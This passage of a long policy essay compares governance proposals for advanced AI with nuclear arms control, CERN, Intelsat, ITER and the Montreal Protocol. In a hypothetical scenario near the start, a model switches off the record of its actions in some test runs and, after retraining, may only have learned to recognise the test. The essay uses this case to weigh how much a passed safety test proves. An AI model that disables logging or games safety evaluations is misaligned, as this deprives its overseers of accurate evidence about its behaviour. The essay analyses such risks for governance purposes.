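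Openness would have helped with one half of the Challenger failure, because the senior managers would have seen the engineers' warning. It might have helped less with the other half, which was that nobody at NASA or Thiokol had put the inspection records together and recognised the trend. Inspectors had found damage to the seals in one type of booster joint only once in the first nine shuttle flights, but they found it on more than half of the flights from the tenth to Challenger's. "The data just jumps off the page at you," a NASA quality manager told the Presidential Commission afterwards. With thousands of outside readers, somebody would probably have noticed the trend sooner.

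People can also see a warning and explain it away. Algorism points out that in the failures described in Plan A's own appendix, the monitoring works but decision-makers respond badly to it. Regulators defer to the companies, officials underestimate the risks in a safety case because they want the project to succeed, and a leader decides to go ahead and dares the world to stop it. Algorism's remedy is a code of conduct for decision-makers that includes telling the truth even when it hurts them. That seems weak on its own, since people who explain a warning away usually believe what they are saying.

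### One failed test, two institutions

Imagine that a joint project with nine member states has trained a model to do AI research. The project is two years late. In a final safety test, the model works through 3,000 simulated jobs in which it could finish sooner by switching off the record of its actions. It switches off the record in nine of them. Four members want to wait, three want to go ahead, and two are undecided.

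First suppose the project regulates itself, and the director who reports on its progress also leads the safety review. The engineers find that the nine jobs had confusing instructions. They retrain the model on similar cases and repeat the test, and it leaves the record on in all 3,000. The director asks the doubters what evidence of danger remains. They suspect the model has only learned to recognise the test, but they can't prove it. The two undecided governments have promised their voters new medicines, so they side with the three that want to proceed, and the project starts using the model without anyone having lied or broken a rule.

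Now suppose an outside regulator has to approve the model. The regulator refuses to accept a second run of the same test, because the engineers have trained the model on cases like those in it. It demands an explanation of the original fault and commissions a new test, which it keeps secret from the project. This takes eight months. One member threatens to leave, and the regulator's budget comes up for renewal, but the regulator doesn't relax its demands. The model then passes the new test.

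How much the pass is worth depends on the test. Say there is a 30% chance that the retraining taught the model to hide the fault instead of removing it. If a sound model always passes, the remaining risk is:

| Share of hidden faults the test catches | Chance that a model which passes still has the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

If the new test catches only 10% of hidden faults, a pass after eight months of independent scrutiny lowers the risk from 30% to 28%. If it catches 90%, a pass lowers the risk much further, but a self-regulating project that used the same test and took the result seriously would have done just as well. An outside regulator makes it much more likely that a failed test stops the project, but it cannot make a pass stronger evidence of safety than the test allows. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggested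 that current methods might not detect a serious problem.

The regulator could still refuse because the test is too weak to meet the burden of proof. That would be the right decision if the stakes were as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But the regulator would then have to refuse every later model until somebody invented a better test, while the project fell further behind and the members grew more impatient.

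## What nuclear control shows

Physicists could usually predict what a bomb or a reactor would do, so nuclear regulators have seldom had to refuse everything while they waited for a better test. That limits what we can learn about alignment from nuclear history. The history is still useful because governments once seriously considered handing the whole technology to an international body, and rivals have since spent decades trying to keep agreements about it.

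### The atomic authority of 1946

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US State Department set up a committee on international control of atomic energy. It was led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Their advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspecting national atomic programmes would not be enough.

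The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. This body would own the world's uranium and other bomb materials (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). It would run the mines, the refineries and every plant that could contribute to a weapon, and do its own research, including on weapons. Countries could keep power stations, but they would get their fuel from the authority and accept its inspectors.

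Ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, any secret national mine is a violation, and inspectors need not prove what the uranium was for. Scher and colleagues take the same approach to oversized training runs.

The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. MacAskill wants half of his project's computing power outside the United States for the same reason. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

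President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had changed the original report's proposals in several ways. No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack. Private companies would keep the mining and refining. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The original report had relied more on openness than on immediate punishment, according to a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

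Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would set penalties for violations in its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

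The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and governments founded a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 1957, as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its laboratories early on, while the United States could go on making bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium deposits.

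Baruch's survey would have mapped Soviet atomic sites, and the Soviets could reasonably fear that the United States would use the map to choose targets. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the Americans held back partly because they had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about where to drop them, a gap the survey would have filled.

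Soviet officials also distrusted the authority itself. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, thought any such body would probably be American in practice. A Chinese official could say the same of MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, where the United States would hold most of the votes.

Better terms might not have helped, though. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control. He was committed to building a bomb from August 1945, opposed letting foreign inspectors in, and did not seem to fear an arms race. Many American officials were no keener on international control. They thought of the bomb as "the winning weapon" and expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. One war plan assumed the monopoly would last until 1956. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

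Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that removing any one of them would probably not have saved it. Technical ignorance about how to control a bomb was not among the main ones. The episode therefore doesn't test Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to joint projects, but it does show that governments can fail to form one even when their scientists understand the technology fairly well. Solving the alignment problem would therefore not produce an agreement by itself.

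### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude for AI

The most hopeful lesson of the Baruch Plan is that frightening technology can make radical proposals respectable, and that hard-headed people sometimes support them. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, officially offered to give it up under an international authority far more powerful than anything else governments were seriously discussing at the time. But support for the plan was weak. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if the United States made no real concessions, and they lost interest when the Soviets turned it down.

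Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a trade-off that better diplomacy can't remove. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other side's military secrets. In 1946, any monitoring that would have satisfied the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

AI differs from the bomb in ways that mostly make agreement harder. Private companies lead its development, and it already has great economic value, whereas nobody in 1946 knew what atomic energy would be worth. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect from abroad than AI development. Once a country can be sure of hitting back after an attack, extra bombs add little, so its government can accept a limit on them. It is harder to see when a government would accept a limit on AI, because there is no obvious point at which a better AI stops being useful.

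Some differences favour an agreement today. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and that their interests were less directly opposed. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had only a research programme. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two might have found a fair bargain more easily if they had been equally strong. American and Chinese AI companies are only months apart, so both countries would give up something similar if they stopped on the same day.

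Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single case. If Stalin had died in 1945, for example, the outcome might have been different. They also expect accidents with nuclear weapons to be easier to manage than accidents with AI, because bombs and power stations are not complex, adaptive, intelligent systems.

### How well the makers understood the technology

The builders of the first bombs and reactors were sometimes badly surprised. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, began to lose power within hours of starting up. Physicists worked out in a few days that xenon, a gas the reaction produces, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Engineers solved the problem by adding more fuel, for which the designers had left room.

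Two Los Alamos scientists died after accidents with the same plutonium core, one in 1945 and the other in May 1946. The second death came between the Acheson–Lilienthal report and Baruch's speech. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Its fallout sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

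These failures were serious, but physicists could measure what had gone wrong and explain it with a theory they already had. Before the first test in 1945, some of them also calculated that a nuclear explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere. Such a fire would have been the closest nuclear equivalent to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a first failure that nobody survives. No one can yet do a comparable calculation to rule out that kind of failure for a superintelligence.

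The design of the international authority contained a mistake. Oppenheimer's group believed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, altering it so that no country could use it in a weapon, and then distribute it for power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible. If governments had adopted the plan, the authority would have distributed fuel around the world based on a false safety claim by some of the leading physicists of the time.

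The authority was going to have its own researchers, so it would probably have discovered the error and tightened its rules. A batch of stolen fuel would have been dangerous, but there would have been time to respond. An AI project that misjudged its model's safety might not have that time.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments eventually agreed on something much more modest. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep them for the time being, but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

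In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty helped keep the number low, but so did American security guarantees, which persuaded several allies that they didn't need their own bombs. Still, the treaty is by most measures the most successful arms agreement of the nuclear age.

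The bargain resembles the one MacAskill would offer to countries outside his AI project. In both, a few countries keep the dangerous technology, and the rest give it up in exchange for some of its benefits. The weak point of the nuclear bargain is the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, which has no deadline. Their arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s, and non-nuclear countries have complained about this ever since. Countries that agree not to build advanced AI would be wise to ask for firmer terms, particularly because a successful AI project might soon no longer need their cooperation.

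Under the treaty, each non-nuclear country tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check. They weigh and sample the material, compare it with the plant's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For fresh material that could go straight into a weapon, it aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month.

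Even this kind of counting has limits. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the total to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, so inspectors also have to watch how the plant operates. For many years they looked mainly at sites governments had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, they learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol, approved in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it and lets them take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

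Safeguards inspectors check whether people are stealing or hiding nuclear material. They don't check whether a reactor is safe, so an unsafe reactor could pass. The IAEA works on safety separately, mostly by giving advice. Safeguards inspectors also don't have to judge how the uranium will behave, because physics predicts that. Chip inspectors would also be checking on people, but nothing in the safeguards system corresponds to judging whether a model is aligned.

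### Reactor safety came later

Nuclear cooperation began before engineers had made the technology safe. The IAEA was 29 years old when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and by then countries were operating several hundred power reactors. Much of what engineers now know about reactor safety, especially about how small faults and human mistakes combine, comes from accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants.

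The Chernobyl accident, in which operators continued a test they should have abandoned, led to much wider cooperation. Within five months, governments agreed on two conventions, one on giving early warning of an accident and the other on helping the affected country. In 1989, the world's nuclear operators formed an association to review one another's plants. Engineers modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, including the control rods whose flaw had helped cause the explosion. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in 1996.

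Each member of the convention writes a report on the safety of its own power stations, normally every three years, and the other members question it at a meeting. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, but it gives engineers and regulators a regular chance to learn from one another, and no government has to hand over control of its reactors.

This history is good evidence for solving alignment step by step, and Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite it. An institution can start before anyone fully understands the technology, and it can help people learn faster once something goes wrong. But nuclear control depended on two conditions that an AI project might lack. The basic physics of a chain reaction was already well understood, so engineers knew what kind of thing they had built. The accidents were also local, so engineers survived to learn from them, as they did with the burst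 boilers.

The learning was also slow. The convention took effect ten years after Chernobyl, about as long as Plan A allows between restarting training and building superintelligence.

### When rivals share safety technology

Enemies have sometimes helped each other with safety while competing in everything else. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies when they do this. Much of this history concerns permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. They protect a country from thieves and its own rogue officers, and protect its enemies from an unauthorised attack.

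| Country the United States might help | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Told Soviet officials about the new locks |
| Russia, 1990s | Worked closely with Russian laboratories on the security of weapons and materials |
| China, 1990s | Declined to share its lock technology |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Helped with guards, equipment and training, but withheld its lock technology |

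Political tension alone doesn't explain this pattern, since the Soviet Union of the early 1960s was a far more dangerous enemy than China was in the 1990s. Ding argues that the technology matters too. The early locks were simple enough that Americans could explain the idea without revealing much about their bombs. Later ones were built deep into the warhead, so a country that wanted real help with them had to let foreign experts work closely with its own, and both sides risked giving away secrets. That takes a lot of trust, some of which American and Russian weapons scientists had built through years of visits to one another's laboratories.

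Cooperation with China went further in civilian areas. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that it began after the political opening of the early 1970s and later included the safety and security of civil nuclear plants. China had started late and was eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre near Beijing for protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage.

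This kind of work can do a lot of good. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits both joint and independent efforts with improving security in the United States, Russia and China. But cooperation rarely survives a serious political dispute. Most of the American work with Russia ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Strategic competition has since also derailed official cooperation with China, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that helped bring American and Chinese experts together at the Beijing centre in July 2026.

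Ding's distinction is useful for AI. Rivals could share the general idea of a safety test, or a warning about a dangerous training method, almost as easily as Americans once described a lock. Inspecting each other's best models together would be much harder, because the inspectors would learn how those models work. Unlike a lock, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, many alignment methods also make a model more useful, since a model that follows instructions better is a better product and perhaps a better weapon.

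Another difference is that American engineers had a working lock before they told anyone about it, whereas no country has an equivalent for superintelligence. This bears on whether alignment must come first, because the nuclear cases are good evidence that adversaries will share safety measures they already have, but weaker evidence that they can discover new ones together.

### How long the agreements lasted

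New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, took effect in February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, almost six years after the inspections stopped.

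Nothing has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but the United States wanted a better treaty that included China. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two sides were not talking (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, as the Associated Press notes in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). At their November summit, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented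 summit* (2026).

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted a much shorter time. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer, and to keep no more than 300 kg of it. In exchange, other countries lifted sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States withdrew anyway in May 2018, under a new president, little more than two years after the deal came into operation. Iran began to break the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by April 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

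Better inspections wouldn't have saved that deal, since the inspectors were doing their job and the inspected country was complying. AI proposals that focus mainly on verification could fail the same way, because one party may decide it no longer likes the bargain.

Other nuclear agreements did better:

| Agreement | In operation | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to now | 56 | Still in force, without North Korea |
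| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea | 1994–2002 | 8 | Collapsed in a dispute over secret enrichment |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | 2 | The United States withdrew |

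Six of the seven lasted at least five years, and five lasted at least ten. If New START counts only until its inspections stopped, four of the seven (57%) reached ten years. *AI 2040* gives an AI deal a similar chance, 52%.

The sample is small, however, and it makes arms control look more successful than it was by leaving out agreements that never took effect, such as the SALT II treaty of 1979. A treaty can also remain in force while a member violates it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. A Chinese negotiator would surely also notice that the United States withdrew in three of the seven cases.

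The end of a nuclear treaty is also less urgent than the end of an AI deal might be. Russia and the United States can each still destroy the other without New START, and neither could gain a decisive advantage in the months after it expired. Forethought worries that a country might gain such an advantage within weeks if the deal in Plan A collapsed.

### MIRI's case for a defensive coalition

In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI's governance researchers think non-proliferation is the wrong model for their treaty, though they accept that it offers useful tools, such as export controls and the tracking of materials. Non-proliferation aims to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, whereas their treaty would stop anyone, including superpowers, from creating it and would restrict the research that leads up to it. They share AI policy researcher Helen Toner's concern that governments will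 struggle to contain dangerous AI while the leading developers keep advancing the technology.

By that reasoning, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model for a joint project than for a halt. A project like MAGIC would let one laboratory develop advanced AI and forbid everyone else from doing so, as the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them.

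MIRI prefers to compare its treaty with a military coalition of rivals against a shared threat. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. Churchill, a fierce anti-communist, sided with Stalin as soon as Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that if American and Chinese leaders saw superintelligence as a danger on that scale, they would care less about their quarrels and find the treaty's cost bearable. It expects the treaty to cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak took more than 40% of America's yearly output.

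Like a wartime coalition, a halt need not be permanent. Coalition members usually plan for what comes after the war, as the Allies did in 1944 when they met at Bretton Woods to design a new financial system. Countries in a halt would likewise use the time to work on the problems that made it necessary.

MIRI acknowledges that people might object that the threat from AI is not clear, not external and perhaps not something a coalition can defeat. The lack of clarity is probably the most serious of these problems. Everyone could see the German army, whereas governments disagree about whether a future AI would be dangerous at all. Governments might still join a coalition for different reasons. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so a government could support it without believing in AI takeover. Such a coalition would be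 broader but less committed, like the Americans who backed international control in 1946 only as long as they had to give up nothing for it.

The Baruch Plan fits the coalition comparison poorly. The countries that failed to agree on it had been allies only a year earlier in World War II, MIRI's best-known example of such a coalition. The alliance fell apart after Germany and Japan surrendered, and Stalin didn't fear the bomb enough for it to replace them as a common threat.

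MIRI concedes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. Of the seven it lists, the Chinese one lasted ten years and none of the others lasted more than six. MIRI's halt might have to last for decades. During a war, allies keep seeing why they need each other, because the enemy keeps attacking. If a halt worked, years would pass without a disaster, and voters and new leaders could easily come to believe that the danger had never been real.

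## What CERN, ITER, Intelsat and the Montreal Protocol show

Wartime coalitions break up once the threat fades, but some peacetime organisations have kept governments working together for decades. The CERN laboratory is more than 70 years old. Three other useful cases are Intelsat, which ran communications satellites; ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France; and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For each, we can ask what nobody knew how to do at the start, what cooperation added, and how bad a failure would have been.

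### CERN

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists left for the United States, where laboratories had far more money. Few European countries could afford an accelerator to rival the American ones. Scientists and officials began pushing for a shared laboratory in 1949, and in 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, to back the idea. The convention establishing CERN took effect in September 1954 with twelve founding states, including Britain, France, Italy and West Germany.

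Konrad Seifert argues, partly from inference, that American officials supported the plan for CERN because they wanted to tie West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. If he is right, the United States helped create CERN for reasons that had little to do with particle physics. Seifert gives most of the credit for persuading European governments to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who wanted research to be free of military secrecy.

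CERN's convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, which is largely what Amaldi wanted. Members could accept these terms because nobody expected discoveries about protons to give anyone a decisive military or commercial advantage. A laboratory building AGI could hardly make the same commitments, because its results might give such an advantage.

By 1952, physicists understood how to speed up protons with electric fields and steer them with magnets. That year, CERN's planners visited Brookhaven, an American laboratory, and learned of a better way to focus the beam. Nobody had yet built a machine that used it, but the theory was solid enough for them to redesign their accelerator around it and more than double its planned energy. The accelerator started up in 1959 and was briefly the most powerful in the world.

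Since then, physicists at CERN have discovered several fundamental particles, including the Higgs boson in 2012. By 2025 the laboratory had 25 member states, which together paid more than a billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Cooperation gave physicists money, equipment and a reason to stay in Europe. If the first accelerator had failed, the members would have lost money and a few years of research.

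### Intelsat and the shrinking American share

Communications satellites were already working when governments set up Intelsat in August 1964. Telstar, built by the American telephone company AT&T, had relayed television across the Atlantic in 1962. NASA's Syncom satellites had then shown that a satellite could match the Earth's rotation and so stay in contact with the same ground stations all day. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls at once.

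Intelsat's members had to agree on who would pay for the system, own it and make decisions. At first the American member, a company named Comsat, held about 61% of the votes and also managed the satellites. On important questions, Comsat needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5% of the votes.

This arrangement was temporary. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the vote. The American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries' traffic grew. Intelsat eventually had more than 100 member countries, and they turned it into a private company in 2001.

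MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would also begin with a temporary arrangement. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would agree permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States had a strong reason to compromise over satellites, because an international telephone network is worth little unless other countries join it. Once the United States had AGI, it might need its partners much less. The partners would be wise to write any later fall in the American share into the first treaty, while they still have chips and chipmaking equipment to bargain with.

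Intelsat's failures also did fairly little lasting harm. In October 1966 a faulty motor left one of its satellites in the wrong orbit, and a replacement went up less than three months later. In 1992 astronauts caught another stranded satellite by hand and fitted it with a new motor.

### ITER

ITER most resembles a joint AI project because its members are trying to do something nobody has done before. In fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. ITER's engineers plan to heat two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to about 150 million °C and hold the resulting plasma in place with magnets.

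Fusion researchers measure success by Q, the power that fusion produces divided by the power used to heat the plasma. ITER's *FAQs* give the record for a magnetic machine as 0.67, set in the 1990s. ITER aims for a Q of at least 10, or 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. At that level the plasma would mostly heat itself, which nobody has yet achieved in a controlled way.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed ITER to President Reagan at their first summit, in November 1985, according to the project's *History*. Choosing a site alone caused an 18-month stalemate. The United States left in 1998 because of the price and returned in 2003. The seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) signed the final agreement in November 2006.

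That year, European fusion officials expected construction to cost €4.7 billion over ten years, with another €5 billion for twenty years of operation, according to *Ministers to initial ITER agreement in Brussels* (2006). The reactor would be complete by 2015, as Johnston (2006), in *ITER fusion reactor gets final approval*, reported. The estimates have since changed several times, and Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists most of the revisions:

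| When officials made the estimate | When ITER would start | Cost of construction |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2015–16 | About €5 billion |
| 2010–12 | 2020 | About €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | €4 billion more |
| 2024 | 2034 | Another €5 billion |

These dates make the latest delay look slightly worse than it is, because the 2025 start would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, while the 2034 start would begin real research. Experiments with deuterium-tritium fuel, the most important kind, have slipped by four years since 2016, from 2035 to 2039.

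Nobody knows ITER's full cost, because members mostly contribute parts rather than money and many don't publish what the parts cost them. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's parts, puts its construction bill at €23.3 billion in 2025 prices in its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026). Europe is responsible for 45.46% of construction, so the total would be about €51 billion if the other members' costs were proportional to their shares. In 2008 prices, Europe's bill alone is €16 billion, more than three times the 2006 estimate for the whole machine.

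Some of ITER's cost overrun arose because the first estimate left things out, such as part of the labour and an allowance for surprises. Steel prices also doubled and concrete prices tripled. But cooperation added to the cost too. Each member wanted its own companies to learn how to make the important parts, so factories on three continents had to build components that fit together precisely. This became harder as the project grew from four members to seven.

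Each member pays for only part of the machine but receives all the scientific results, and ITER argues that no member could have built it alone. The work has also gone better lately. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that by July 2026 engineers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core, almost six months early.

ITER has also survived political disputes that ended other joint work. Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026). CERN, by contrast, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. Governments probably find ITER easier to tolerate because its results won't give anyone a military advantage soon and because replacing a member's parts would be expensive.

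Other groups have made progress without waiting for ITER. In 2022, researchers at an American national laboratory used a quite different method to get 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. At least 43 private ventures are also working on fusion. The European Court of Auditors warns that such competition could make ITER less relevant, particularly as its planned end has moved from 2042 to 2059.

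ITER is a warning about how slowly a joint project can move. If someone else builds a working fusion plant first, ITER's members can buy one, but a joint AI project that started 19 years late would have lost its lead long before then.

ITER is also a useful example of safety regulation. France's nuclear regulator paused assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. ITER's managers had planned one safety case for the machine's whole life, but they will now make one for each stage, using what they learn to prepare the next. This is close to what Pachocki and Hastings-Woodhouse want for AI.

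ITER can be approved in stages because physics limits the damage from an early mistake. ITER's *Safety and the environment* explains that the reactor will hold less than four grams of fuel at any moment, and that the reaction stops if anything disturbs it. Regulators could approve AI in stages too, but they would have no comparable assurance that a model would stop by itself when something went wrong.

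### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that states can usefully cooperate on a technical problem before it is solved. Governments agreed to limit a group of valuable chemicals before anyone had substitutes for all their uses, and the limits helped produce those substitutes.

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

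The danger to the ozone layer was far from proven when negotiations began in 1986. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the regions where most people live. British scientists had found a seasonal "hole" over Antarctica, but most researchers thought it might be an anomaly. European governments, Japan and the Soviet Union insisted that alternatives to CFCs did not exist or cost too much.

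Governments still signed the treaty in September 1987 and agreed to halve the use of CFCs by 1998. This is an encouraging sign that states could limit AI even while experts disagree about the danger. But halving CFC use was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up more capable AI would be, and governments took 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning to agree to it.

#### How the limits became stricter

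The Montreal Protocol's designers expected to revise it. Independent panels of experts report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Many of these experts come from industry, so governments can hear from engineers what is possible. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined the first four panel reports and included options for stricter limits.

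Members can change the treaty in two ways. An *adjustment* speeds up the schedule for a chemical already on the list. If members can't reach consensus, a large majority can adopt it, and it binds every member without further ratification. An *amendment*, the usual way to add a chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 and 1992 members moved from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out of CFCs, and the list grew over time from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

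An AI treaty could closely copy the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits without new ratification, since members would have to lower any limit on training compute more often than national parliaments could ratify a new treaty. Expert panels like the Protocol's could also report on which safety methods had worked on the latest models, but they would have to meet far more often than every four years.

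The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a reason to join, because members could not trade CFCs with non-members and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. The treaty also created a fund to help poorer countries switch to alternatives, and every UN member state eventually joined. Within a decade of the signing, CFC production and use had fallen by more than 80%.

Governments could also catch violations of the Montreal Protocol through measurements of the atmosphere. Around 2013, factories in eastern China started using a banned CFC again. Scientists who measure the gas in the air noticed that its level was falling more slowly than it should have, and they published their findings in 2018. Emissions dropped after China cracked down. This method would not detect a secret AI training run, which leaves no such trace in the air.

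#### How far substitutes were in sight

The common claim that the Montreal Protocol was easy because companies already had substitutes for CFCs is only partly true. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified the most important replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. But before any candidate could become a product, engineers still had to learn whether it was poisonous, whether it would damage equipment, and how to use it in thousands of different machines.

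Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the treaty caused this work. She compared patents and scientific papers mentioning 14 promising substitutes with those mentioning chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. She estimated that the treaty increased patents mentioning the substitutes by about 400% and papers by about 500% after 1987. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%.

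The number of patents rose gradually. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. Dugoua concludes that modest but binding limits pushed companies to innovate, which made stricter limits cheaper to meet and therefore easier to agree on.

New chemicals replaced only some of the ozone-depleting substances, though. The American think tank C2ES (2015) estimates that recycling, lower emissions and different methods, such as pump sprays, replaced up to 85% of them. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, cautions against giving governments all the credit for forcing companies to innovate, because companies controlled the technology and had considerable influence over the outcome.

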